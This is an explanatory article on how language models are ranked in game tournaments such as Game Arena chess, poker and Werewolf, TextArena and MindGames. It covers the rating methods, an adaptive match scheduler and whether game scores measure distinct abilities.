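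Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no cycles in 31,472 games of Werewolf between eight language models. For each pair, they counted how often one model had done better than the other in the same game, drew an arrow from the overall winner to the loser, and checked whether any arrows formed a circle. Random samples of only 1,000 games, however, contained about two cycles on average, compared with 0.047 in samples as large as the full set.

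The cycles in the small samples were therefore mostly noise. A researcher who finds a cycle in a short tournament should collect more games before concluding that the models' styles counter each other. The result covers only one game and eight models, and Bradley–Terry requires more than an absence of cycles. Even if A usually beats B, B usually beats C and A usually beats C, the odds may not multiply as the formula requires.

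Some evidence also suggests that related models have not badly distorted Game Arena's ranking. Only four companies supplied all 39 models in the pool, so many are closely related. But when 16 new models joined, only two of the 105 pairs among the 15 unchanged models switched order, and none of the 15 moved by more than one place relative to the others.

### Counting chips in poker

A chess win counts the same however many pieces are left on the board, but in poker the margin matters, because a player who wins many small pots and loses a few huge ones can lose chips overall. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore ranked poker players by big blinds won per 100 hands. The big blind is a forced bet at the start of each hand, worth two chips in their tournament, so a result of +10 means a profit of 20 chips per 100 hands. They calculated the intervals by resampling whole 100-hand episodes instead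 of single hands, because the models remember what their opponent did earlier in an episode, which means its hands are not independent.

This measure can produce a different ranking from counting wins. Grok 4 came third of ten models, with a profit of 27.1 big blinds per 100 hands, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the most one-sided result in the tournament. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that Grok 4 ranked third because it made large profits in a few favorable pairings. o3 won or drew eight of its nine pairings but earned only slightly more than Grok 4, at 29.7.

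GPT-5 mini lost 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands, about two-thirds of all the losses in the tournament. Its presence helped whichever models were best at taking its chips. It still won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which finished two places higher and lost only 15.2 big blinds per 100 hands. Without GPT-5 mini, the other models might well have finished in a different order.

Both measures are legitimate. Profit rewards exploiting weak opponents as much as possible, which is a large part of skill in poker, while counting victories rewards consistency. The later ten-game leaderboard counts victories, scoring each 100-hand poker episode as one win, draw or loss regardless of the margin. It scores Bargaining episodes the same way, so a deal that is good for both models cannot improve both their ratings.

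### Games with more than two players

Bradley–Terry compares two players at a time. For a game with a single winner among many, researchers can use an extension called the Plackett–Luce model. A player's chance of winning is its own skill divided by the sum of everyone's skills:

P(i wins) = s<sub>i</sub> / (s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub> + … + s<sub>n</sub>)

With two players, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, applied the version for more than two players to a game in which seven models vote each other out until one wins. The top model, GPT-5.5, had an estimated skill of 5.64. Against six opponents who each had a skill of 1, it would win 5.64/11.64, or 48%, of games, compared with 14% if all seven were equal. It actually won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, against a changing mix of opponents.

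Murphy used a Bayesian version of the method, which starts with the same broad assumption about every model's skill and updates it with the results. This gives each model a credible interval, a range that contains its true skill with 95% probability if the assumptions hold. Two models' intervals can overlap even when their order is nearly certain. The interval is 3.73 to 7.97 for GPT-5.5 and 2.07 to 4.57 for second-placed GPT-5.2, but the calculated probability that GPT-5.5 is the better player is 99.8%.

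The method needs many games to rank models precisely when only the winner counts. A model that comes second gets no more credit than the one voted out first, so many of the 49 models still had wide uncertainty intervals after 999 games. The method also assumes that the ratio between two models' chances of winning does not depend on who else is playing. That is doubtful in a game of alliances and votes, and Murphy notes that models' tendency to vote for finalists from their own company contradicts it.

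### Role, model, model

Werewolf adds a further complication because its players have different roles. Two of the eight are werewolves, and the other six form the village team: a seer who can discover other players' roles, a doctor who can protect someone each night, and four ordinary villagers. The two teams do not have equal chances of winning. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview played all eight parts, the village won 56.7% of the time, even after Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues adjusted the rules to make the game fairer. A model's overall win rate therefore depends partly on the roles it happened to get.

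The researchers adapted the equilibrium method from Liu and colleagues, with roles in place of prompts. It works as follows:

1. Calculate how often each model wins in each role.
2. Set up an imaginary game with three players. One chooses a role, and each of the others chooses a language model to play it.
3. Give each model-chooser the difference between its model's win rate in that role and its rival's. If one model wins 60% of its games as seer and the other 45%, the first chooser gets +0.15 and the second −0.15.
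4. Give the role-chooser the size of the difference, here 0.15, whichever model is ahead. It therefore prefers roles that separate the models.
5. Allow for uncertainty in the win rates. Before solving the game, the software replaces each raw comparison with the probability that one model's true win rate is higher than the other's. For noisy data, this probability is close to one half, so an apparent difference that may be luck has less influence.
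6. Find a correlated equilibrium. This is a set of probabilities for combinations of a role and two models, such that no player who learns its own part of the combination would gain by choosing something else. Among the possible solutions, the software takes the one that spreads the probabilities as widely as possible.
7. Rate each model by its average result against the combinations of role and opponent that this equilibrium produces.

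The spreading in step 6 keeps the ranking from depending on a single role. In an ordinary equilibrium, the role-chooser might always pick the role with the largest differences, and a few lucky games in that role could then distort every rating.

The final ratings, which ran from +0.10% to −6.78%, are hard to interpret without knowing the method. The individual steps are more informative because they show how much each role contributes to a model's result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did poorly as seer. Elo ratings and two voting methods ranked the eight models in the same order as this more elaborate calculation. Its main benefit here was narrower intervals, which made it easier to tell the best models apart.

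### One leaderboard for ten games

The November 2026 leaderboard combines the results of all ten games in a single Bradley–Terry calculation. Poker had 29,932 episodes and chess had 8,838, so weighting every result equally would give poker more than three times as much influence as chess. Plomecka and colleagues therefore divide the weight of each result by the number of results in that game, which gives every game the same total weight.

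Weighting all ten games equally gives half the total weight to five fairly similar ones, the board games with perfect information, much as a copied opponent would count twice. The researchers tried six other ways of combining the results, including equal weight for each category of game and an average of each model's ranks. At most 31 of the 741 pairs of models changed order, and no model moved by more than five places. The same four models led under five of the six alternatives, and they still led when the researchers left out any one game. The weighting therefore has fairly little effect on the top of the ranking, at least for these ten games.

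### When to stop testing

A full round-robin requires many more matches as the number of models grows. Ten models form 45 pairs, but 39 form 741, and each pair has to play each of ten games many times. Much of this effort is wasted. If one model has easily won its first few matches against an opponent that has also lost to much weaker models, another 30 matches will almost certainly not change their order.

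Plomecka and colleagues wrote a scheduler that spends less on such pairs. Each pair starts with a target number of episodes: 40 in most games, 80 in Four in a Row and Bargaining, and 200 in poker, half of them in each seating order. About every four minutes, the scheduler calculates Bradley–Terry ratings for each game from the results so far. It then estimates how confident it can be about which model in each pair is stronger:

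q = Φ(|d| / √V)

Here d is the estimated difference in skill, V is the uncertainty in that difference (its variance), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the ratio into a number between 0.5 and 1. A larger difference or a smaller uncertainty brings q closer to 1. Games against shared opponents also reduce the uncertainty, so the scheduler can rank a pair with confidence after very few games between them.

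The target stays the same if the confidence q is 0.95 or lower. Above that, the scheduler multiplies the target by 1 − x³, where x rises from 0 to 1 as q rises from 0.95 to 1. Suppose the target in one seating order is 100 episodes and q is 0.98. Then x is 0.6, the multiplier is 0.784 and the new target is 78. If the models have already played 60 episodes, the scheduler requests 18 more. If they have played 78 or more, it requests none, but it can resume testing if later results lower q.

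Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other played 95.6% of their maximum number of episodes, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 15.5%. The scheduler used 147,015 episodes in total, 61.7% fewer than the 384,200 needed for every pair to play its maximum. Running the models cost $1.438 million instead of $3.807 million. Poker accounted for 72.5% of the money spent because each model makes more than 250 decisions in one episode, which costs about $35 in total.

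The size of the saving depends on the maximum, which the researchers set for practical reasons rather than by calculating how many episodes they needed. A fairer test compares the scheduler with an even split of the same number of games. The researchers did this by using the scheduler to replay an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 scheduled games. The scheduler stopped after 1,462 games on average and put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full tournament, compared with 97.9% for an even split of 1,462 games.

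Most of the saving therefore came from playing fewer games, which would have worked fairly well without careful selection. Choosing the right games roughly halved the remaining errors, and an even split would have needed about 2.5 times as many games to do as well. The scheduler did not estimate the size of the gaps any better, with a typical error of 36 Elo points compared with 34 for the even split, because it is designed to stop once it is clear which model is stronger, even if the size of the gap is still uncertain.

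When a new model is added, the scheduler starts it with the full target against every current model, but the existing models keep their old results. Adding the last 16 models took 81,636 episodes, 63.4% fewer than the maximum for those pairs.

### A correction for team games

The figure of 61.7% is somewhat too high because the scheduler miscounted results in two games, Word Association and Coin Game. In both, two copies of one model play against two copies of another. The scheduler recorded a result for each pairing of opposing players, so the single win or loss in each episode counted as four results. This made its estimates seem more certain than they were, and it stopped some pairs of models too early.

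Plomecka and colleagues report the error and estimate its effect. The eight unaffected games saved 61.9% of episodes. If the scheduler had played every pair in the two team games to the maximum, the saving across all ten games would still have been 53.3%. The researchers' best estimate with correct counting is 58.9%. The team games are cheap to run, so the financial saving is still at least 61.0%, compared with the reported 62.2%. The leaderboard itself counts each team episode only once.

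### What a single strength leaves out

The researchers' main caveat about the leaderboard is that it assumes one strength can summarize a model's performance across all ten games. This can be far from true, so the expected score between two models in the overall ranking need not resemble their expected score in any actual game. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon leads Gemini 4 Argon by 63 points at the top of the leaderboard, which gives it an expected score of 59% against Argon. Their chess ratings imply 83%, and their ratings in Dots and Boxes, where Carbon came last, imply just 3%.

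The average gap between two models is 235 points within a single game but 92 points on the combined scale, because a model's advantages in some games often cancel out its disadvantages in others.

The scheduler can also skew ratings when a single strength doesn't fully describe each model. In a simulation, the researchers removed each model from the results and had the scheduler test it again as if it were new. The top three models ended up 61 to 71 points below their actual ratings, a drop about the size of the gap between first and second place. The drop came from the choice of opponents rather than bad luck. The simulated scheduler quickly stopped playing lopsided pairings and concentrated on close ones, which pulled the strongest models toward the middle. If a single strength did describe each model, the mix of opponents would make little difference on average.

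The ranking lost less accuracy than the ratings. Models finished an average of 1.3 places from their actual position, compared with 2.7 when the same number of episodes was split evenly. Plomecka and colleagues also publish ten separate rankings for readers interested in a particular game, and these do not require a model to be equally strong at everything.

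## What happened when language models played each other?

TextArena, a website where language models play text-based games against each other and against people, opened in January 2025, before Game Arena. Guertler, Cheng and colleagues (2025) count 74 games in *TextArena*: 16 for one player, 47 for two and 11 for larger groups. Some are puzzles such as Sudoku and Minesweeper, while others require negotiation or bluffing. Volunteers can add games and enter their own models, and 283 models had taken part when the paper came out.

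TextArena uses TrueSkill, a rating method that can handle teams and varying numbers of players. Every new player starts at 25 with a wide margin of uncertainty, and a surprising result moves the rating further than an expected one. All human visitors share a single entry called "Humanity". This entry allows only a rough comparison with people, since its rating depends on who visits the site.

In 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the ranking with 29.6, ahead of Qwen-Max with 28.1 and Gemini 2.0 with 27.5, according to IBM Research's *Can LLMs learn social skills by playing games?* By then the models had played more than 100,000 games. Guertler and colleagues caution that results on the site depend on how well a model understands the rules and answer format, as well as how well it plays. For example, some reasoning models revealed their own cards or secret roles mid-game.

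### Custom-built players at MindGames

MindGames, a contest at the 2025 NeurIPS conference on AI, used four of TextArena's games. Teams entered agents, each made of a language model plus any prompts, software and extra training the team chose to add. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on 944 agents from 76 teams. One division admitted only models with published weights and fewer than 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the other had no size limit.

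| Game | Players | What they do | Final-stage games with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 2 | Secretly divide troops among three battlefields | 8.5% |
| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | Talk, then privately choose to cooperate with or betray each opponent, over several rounds | 0% |
| Codenames | 4 | Give and interpret one-word clues to find their team's words | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | 6 | Try to expose the hidden mafia, or hide among the villagers | 50.3% |

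The agents first played on an open ladder while their teams kept improving them. The organizers then froze the entries, reset the ratings and ran a final stage of 4,264 games. They used TrueSkill again, ranking the agents once for Secret Mafia and once for the other three games combined.

A team called In2AI won the three-game ranking in both divisions with the same small model, a version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B. The team had trained it on the games by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that strengthens choices leading to good results. In the division without a size limit, In2AI finished ahead of entries that relied on prompting OpenAI's GPT-5. The ranking therefore reflects how well the teams prepared their agents at least as much as which language model was best.

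When one team gave its Secret Mafia agent a system for remembering and making deductions, the agent's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After the team trained the underlying model on examples from a stronger model, the same design won 45% of its games.

Many games contained mistakes that had little to do with strategy. In Codenames, agents gave illegal clues that revealed hidden words, and each of these clues ended the game. In Secret Mafia, they made invalid moves and sometimes tried to protect players who were already out. The Prisoner's Dilemma had no recorded errors, but its software replaced invalid choices with a default, so the agents may have made errors that weren't recorded.

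These errors made some rankings hard to interpret. *MINDGAMES* concludes that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Colonel Blotto gave fairly clean results, while the Codenames ranking mixed skill with the ability to avoid illegal clues. In Secret Mafia, a small number of error-prone agents distorted the results. An agent could rise in the ranking because its opponents made errors, even if it was no better than them at deception or deduction.

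In the contest, a player's chance of winning could also depend heavily on its role. One team raised its villagers' win rate from 16% to 60%, but its mafia players were already winning 88% to 96% of the time. Even so, several teams found that models playing the mafia tended to avoid outright lies.

### Three games under equal conditions

Game Arena tests the models themselves, without any custom preparation. After an opening chess exhibition between language models in August 2025, Google added poker and Werewolf in February 2026 and streamed three days of matches, with commentary by the chess grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and well-known poker players (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). Such events are meant for an audience. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues instead analyzed full round-robins with many more games.

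The tests included 11 models from five companies, as of February 2026. Every model ran with its provider's default settings, without extra training, search or other tools. All 11 played chess, ten played poker and eight played Werewolf.

Each pair of models in the chess tournament played 40 games, for a total of 2,200. The tournament used the harness described earlier, which does not list the legal moves.

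In poker, each pair played 20,000 hands of no-limit Texas Hold'em with mirrored cards, for a total of 900,000 hands. Both players started every hand with 100 big blinds, so earlier losses could not leave a model short of chips. The instructions, which professional poker players helped write, told the models to maximize their expected winnings, starting from a balanced strategy that is hard to exploit and departing from it when the opponent showed a weakness. If a model chose an illegal action twice in a row, the software made it check, or fold if there was a bet to call.

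Werewolf alternates between night and day. At night the doctor and the seer use their powers, and the two werewolves choose a victim. In the morning the moderator announces any death and reveals the victim's role. The survivors then talk for up to two rounds and vote on whom to exile. The village wins if it exiles both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the remaining players.

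The models played 31,472 games, and the software assigned the eight roles at random. On each turn, a model wrote reasoning that the others could not see, along with a public message, a vote or another action. Its instructions put the team's victory ahead of its own survival, since a villager may have to sacrifice itself to expose a werewolf.

The table shows the results. Chess ratings are in Elo points above the weakest model, poker results are in big blinds won per 100 hands, and the Werewolf figures are the equilibrium ratings explained in the previous section. A dash means the model did not take part.

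| Model | Chess | Poker | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | −15.2 | +0.10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | +5.5 | −0.36% |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | −1.12% |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | −5.28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | −19.2 | −5.23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | −6.78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | −1.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | −3.67% |
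| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 | – |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first in chess and Werewolf but eighth of ten in poker. The two larger Claude models were near the bottom in chess, yet both made a profit at poker.

Some early press coverage missed this difference. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top places in all the rankings, and poker was one of the games it described. Google had claimed this only for chess and Werewolf in its February 2 announcement, and said the poker ranking would follow two days later. In the full poker results, Gemini 3 Flash finished sixth and Gemini 3 Pro eighth.

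### Chess games were decided after the opening

In chess, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was rated 1,089 points above Claude Opus 4.5, which implies odds of more than 500 to one in its favor. Nobody can measure such odds directly in 40 games, so the figure depends heavily on results against models rated between the two, but there is little doubt that Gemini played better.

To find out when the stronger models gained their advantage, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate every position. They converted its evaluations into estimated chances of winning and averaged them for each stage of the game. The models were roughly level in the opening, but their chances diverged quickly in the middlegame, where the two Gemini models pulled ahead and the weakest models steadily lost ground. Gemini 3 Pro gained on almost every opponent this way, but its chances against Gemini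 3 Flash stayed close to even.

The models' equal performance in the opening is weak evidence of equal understanding, since they may know popular openings from their training data. But the pattern was the same in the version of the tournament with varied openings.

Illegal moves also became more common as the games went on. In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half. The Gemini models averaged fewer than 0.2 retries per game, and GPT-5.2 usually needed well under one. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five, and often more than ten. One frequent mistake was to ignore a check and propose a move that left the king under attack.

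A model can therefore get a low chess rating because it chooses poor moves or because it loses track of where the pieces are. The second problem is partly a result of the test design. A harness that listed the legal moves would prevent most of these errors, but it would also remove part of what the researchers wanted to test.

Kelly argues that the Gemini models succeeded by relying on pattern recognition and a kind of intuition, much as people do. Their written reasoning refers to familiar chess concepts such as pawn structure and king safety. The ratings don't test this explanation. A model can mention these concepts even if something else determines its move, so researchers would have to check whether changing the reasoning also changes the move.

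### Poker punished both caution and recklessness

GPT-5.2 was the only model with a winning record against all nine opponents, taking 57% to 76% of its matches against each. It made a profit of 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, with a 95% confidence interval of 40 to 54, which is above the intervals of all the other models. Either o3 or Grok 4 could be second, since their intervals overlap (22 to 38 for o3 and 15 to 39 for Grok 4).

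This conclusion required a large number of hands. Each model played about 180,000, compared with about 3,800 in PokerBattle, an earlier online tournament for language models. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so an interval based on 3,800 hands would be about seven times as wide, other things being equal. GPT-5.2's interval would then run from roughly −2 to 95, and we could not be confident that it was a winning player.

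GPT-5 mini lost 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands, more than it would have lost by folding every hand. In a two-player game, a player that always folds loses half a big blind when it posts the small blind and at most one big blind when it posts the big blind. These positions alternate, so it loses at most 75 big blinds per 100 hands.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues looked for explanations in how the models bet before the first shared cards appeared. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the most cautious, raising with 53% of its hands when it was first to act and folding 44% of the time when its opponent raised first. Experienced players consider this too timid in a two-player game because it gives away many forced bets. GPT-5.2 raised 92% of the time and folded to only 8% of raises.

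But aggression alone did not make a model win. GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands, even more than GPT-5.2, and lost more than twice as much as GPT-5.2 won. Grok 4 answered an opponent's raise with another raise 57% of the time, the highest figure in the tournament, and did well. The two Claude models usually just called, and they also made money. Much of the difference in results may therefore come from decisions later in the hand, which these statistics do not cover.

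### Werewolf separated the models less clearly

Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest Werewolf rating. Its interval, from −0.01% to 0.21%, is just above Gemini 3 Flash Preview's. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 came next, too close to rank reliably. GPT-5 mini ranked last and had a negative effect in every role.

The same eight models had much closer ordinary Elo ratings in Werewolf, where 151 points separated first from last, than in chess, where the gap was 1,136 points. This is not surprising in a game for eight players, where even an excellent player may lose because its teammates vote for the wrong suspect.

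Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues measured a model's value to its team by estimating how the team's win rate would change if it replaced another model. Gemini 3 Pro raised the estimated win rate in every role, whichever model it replaced. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 also improved most teams, while GPT-5 mini and the two Grok models generally weakened them.

The researchers had less success finding out which models worked well together. The eight models form 28 possible pairs, but even with 31,472 games, 48% of the comparisons between one pair and another had no data. The available results were too close to identify the best partnership.

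Simple measures of behavior were not very informative either. Nearly all the models appeared to vote successfully because they tended to agree on a target during the discussion. A model could therefore vote with the group even if it privately suspected someone else. Survival was also a poor measure, since a player sometimes helps its team most by letting itself be eliminated.

### Ten games and 39 models

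By November 2026 Game Arena had a broader and more current ranking. Plomecka and colleagues describe a suite of ten games that includes chess and poker but not Werewolf. They report 147,015 episodes played by 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, so the ranking leaves out DeepSeek and the other Chinese developers. The results run to November 11, or to October 8 for poker.

| Game | Aim | Top-rated model | Elo gap between first and last |
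|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Checkmate the opponent's king | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,648 |
| Checkers | Capture or block all the opponent's pieces | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,375 |
| Lines of Action | Bring all one's own pieces together in a connected group | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,274 |
| Four in a Row | Line up four tokens | Gemini 4 Carbon | 995 |
| Dots and Boxes | Draw lines to complete more boxes than the opponent | Claude Fable 5.2 | 907 |
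| Word Association | Find the team's words from one-word clues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 706 |
| Dark Hex | Connect two sides of the board without seeing the opponent's stones | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 544 |
| Coin Game | Collect coins that suit either teammate, without talking | GPT-5.5 | 514 |
| Poker | Win chips over 100 hands | GPT-6 Astra | 439 |
| Bargaining | Negotiate a valuable share of the items | Gemini 4 Carbon | 317 |

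The gaps between stronger and weaker models were largest in the five board games in which both players see everything. In the other five games, weaker models beat or drew with stronger ones more often. Luck probably explains part of this in poker, and in Bargaining a model can do well only if its opponent accepts a deal.

Gemini 4 Carbon leads the combined ranking with a rating of 424. It has the highest rating in six games, although in checkers its interval overlaps with those of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. It is a close second in Dark Hex and the Coin Game but, surprisingly, last in Dots and Boxes.

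Carbon produced about 46,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn in Dots and Boxes, more than in any other game, so it is unlikely that it played poorly because it reasoned too little. The ratings alone cannot show whether it misjudged the positions or had a technical problem, such as running out of room for its answer.

Gemini 4 Argon (361) and Claude Fable 5.2 (356) follow Carbon and are effectively tied for second, since their intervals overlap. GPT-6 Astra (313) is clearly fourth. GPT-5.5 (284) and GPT-6.1 Sol (278) are also too close to separate, and Sol's interval slightly overlaps Gemini 3.8 Flash's (266). Claude Opus 5 (248) is clearly behind these three and clearly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 (232).

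In the middle of the ranking, the 11 models from GPT-6.1 Terra in 14th place to GPT-5.2 in 24th are within 34 points of each other. A 34-point lead gives an expected score of only 55%.

The top three models have not played poker, so GPT-6 Astra is the highest-ranked model with results in every game. Missing games seem to have little effect on the overall order. When Plomecka and colleagues ranked only the 26 models that had played all ten games, five of the 325 pairs changed order.

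The suite also provides a check on the earlier study, because five models took part in both. In chess, they finished in the same order each time: Gemini 3 Flash Preview, o3, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap between the first two changed only from 288 points to 284. In poker, the order was also the same in both studies, but it differed from the order in chess: GPT-5.2, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5 mini. The later poker ranking counts episodes won rather than chips, so the result doesn't depend on one way of keeping score. Chess and poker each seem to measure something stable about these models, though the results don't show what it is.

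Google's models have had mixed results at poker since the first study. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is tenth in the combined ranking but came 27th of 28 in poker, and Gemini 3.5 Flash came last. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash came fifth, so not all Gemini models are weak at poker.

### What a higher rating costs

Plomecka and colleagues also compared each model's rating with the average price of one turn, adjusted so that every game counts equally. For six of the 39 models, no alternative was both cheaper and higher-rated:

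| Model | Cents per turn | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.13 | 78 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.23 | 119 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 1.04 | 211 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.40 | 278 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7.24 | 361 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 27.74 | 424 |

Carbon costs more than 200 times as much per turn as Luna. Over this range, ratings rise by about 45 points on average with each doubling of the price, which gives the more expensive model an expected score of 56% against the cheaper one. The step from Argon to Carbon brings the smallest gain relative to the increase in price, with Carbon rated 63 points higher at almost four times the price.

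Outside this group, a high price doesn't reliably indicate strength. Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 are among the six most expensive models, but they ranked 27th, 29th and 22nd. Claude Opus 4.7 costs about 80 times as much per turn as Claude Haiku 5.5, but their intervals overlap. This is partly because newer models often play better for the same money. All six models in the table joined after the first 23.

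Longer reasoning does not guarantee better play. In checkers, Carbon used about 19,000 tokens per turn and GPT-6 Astra about 3,000, yet the tournament results did not clearly show which was better. Grok 4.7 used the most tokens of any model in Bargaining, about 66,000 per turn, but finished 26th.

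## Do games measure several abilities, or only skill at the game?

Doing well at most games plausibly requires several abilities, but it does not follow that a score shows how much of each ability a player has. A model can make a profit at poker because it reads its opponents well or because they fold too often, and the profit alone does not show which. The different rankings in chess and poker suggest that the two games test different abilities, but do not show which ones.

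### From a score to an ability

Psychologists have the same problem with traits they can't observe directly, such as personality. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, and only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity.

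If a test measures planning, its scores should agree with scores on other planning tests (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity). They should also predict how well a model plans outside the test (predictive validity).

Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a complex ability separately and checking whether something unrelated, such as an awkward answer format, is lowering models' scores. A chess rating alone does neither, because bad moves and illegal moves both lower it.

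### Skill that training can buy

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, raised a more basic objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A system's skill at a task depends on how well it learns, but also on how much knowledge its makers built in and how much it has practiced. With enough of either, its makers can raise its skill as high as they like without making it better at learning. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and experiences into skill at new tasks. For example, if two people have the same chess rating but one needed 100 hours of practice and the other 10,000, we would not call them equally quick learners.

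It is hard to correct a language model's chess results for the effect of training on chess, because outsiders rarely know how much chess was in the training data. One response is to test models on many games, since a developer can prepare a model for chess fairly cheaply but would have to spend more to prepare it for hundreds of games. Another is to use unfamiliar games, as the general game-playing contests of the 2000s did, although those contests gave the programs the rules.

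ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet's foundation ARC Prize launched in March 2026, also withholds the rules. Its two-dimensional, single-player puzzle games have no stated goal either, so the player has to experiment to find out how each game works and what counts as success. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, in keeping with Chollet's view that efficiency is part of intelligence.

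The best models now do very well on ARC-AGI-3, but their scores depend heavily on the harness. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000, with a standard harness that lets a model choose what notes to keep. The same model scored 99.9% with a different setup called a Provider Adapter, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with an adapter in the results that ARC Prize released on December 4. Tufa Labs won that year's separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%.

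OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6, improved once the harness kept the model's reasoning between turns and condensed older material when the record grew too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

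Unfamiliar games thus address part of Chollet's objection, since a model cannot recall how to play them. But a model may still score low because the software discarded what the model had learned a few moves earlier, and such a score is weak evidence of how well the model explores or plans.

### When a model can't see the board

*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) measured this effect of the harness in six video games. The researchers tested 13 models with a harness that could describe the screen in text, keep a record of recent moves and add written lessons from earlier mistakes. Ten of the models could also play from screenshots alone. Without the harness, 60% of their game runs beat random play, compared with 86.7% of runs with it.

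In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one careless push can make a level impossible. Seven of the ten models scored zero without the harness, but only four of the same ten did with it. In 2048, where players slide and merge numbered tiles, random play scored 100.4. The researchers switched parts of the harness on separately in these two games, with the following average scores over three runs:

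| Model and game | No harness | Memory only | Text description only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, Sokoban | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o, 2048 | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 2048 | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 |

o4-mini's whole gain in Sokoban came from receiving the board as text. It could evidently plan better than its first score suggested, but it had trouble reading the picture. For GPT-4o in 2048, nearly all the gain came from memory. The same game can therefore test mainly vision under one harness and mainly planning under another.

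OpenAI's o3, the strongest player in the study, wrote the memory module's lessons for every model, so some of GPT-4o's improvement may reflect o3's understanding of the game.

### Which other tests agree with games

If Sokoban tests reasoning, models that do well at it should also do well on other tests of reasoning. *LMGAME-BENCH* checked this by comparing how eight models ranked on games and on 20 established benchmarks. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Sokoban correlated most strongly with mathematics and coding, and the courtroom game Ace Attorney with a language test. Tetris and 2048 correlated with puzzles that require spotting patterns. The researchers left out Super Mario Bros. because its results varied too much from run to run.

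They also tried to work backward from scores to abilities. They arranged the results in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and looked for a few hidden abilities that could reproduce it:

score of model i on test j ≈ a<sub>i1</sub>w<sub>1j</sub> + a<sub>i2</sub>w<sub>2j</sub> + …

Here a<sub>i1</sub> is how much model i has of the first ability, and w<sub>1j</sub> is how heavily test j depends on it. The calculation uses only the scores to find every value on the right-hand side. The researchers interpreted four of the resulting abilities as language and general knowledge, coding, puzzle-solving, and physical reasoning. Ace Attorney depended mostly on language and general knowledge, Sokoban on puzzle-solving and physical reasoning, and Candy Crush on coding and puzzle-solving.

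This fits the idea that each game draws on its own mixture of abilities, but the evidence is weak. Many different sets of hidden abilities can reproduce the same table, and the researchers warn that the ones they found may not have a clear human meaning. They also predicted the rankings from scores in language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. The predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.93 for Sokoban but at only 0.25 for 2048. Each formula had six adjustable numbers, so a close fit to eight models could easily be due to chance.

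Model size is a further problem because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Scores on a puzzle game and a mathematics test can therefore correlate even if the two have nothing else in common. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the "abilities" researchers extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for size. When Kearns explicitly included size in the statistical model, the single dominant ability that had seemed to explain most of the results disappeared.

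A model's familiarity with a game can also make its score misleading. In Ace Attorney, models whose output most resembled fans' transcripts of the game tended to score highest. This correlation disappeared after the researchers masked names, reworded the text and required the models to reason explicitly. Before those changes, a high score could have reflected memory of the script as well as skill with language.

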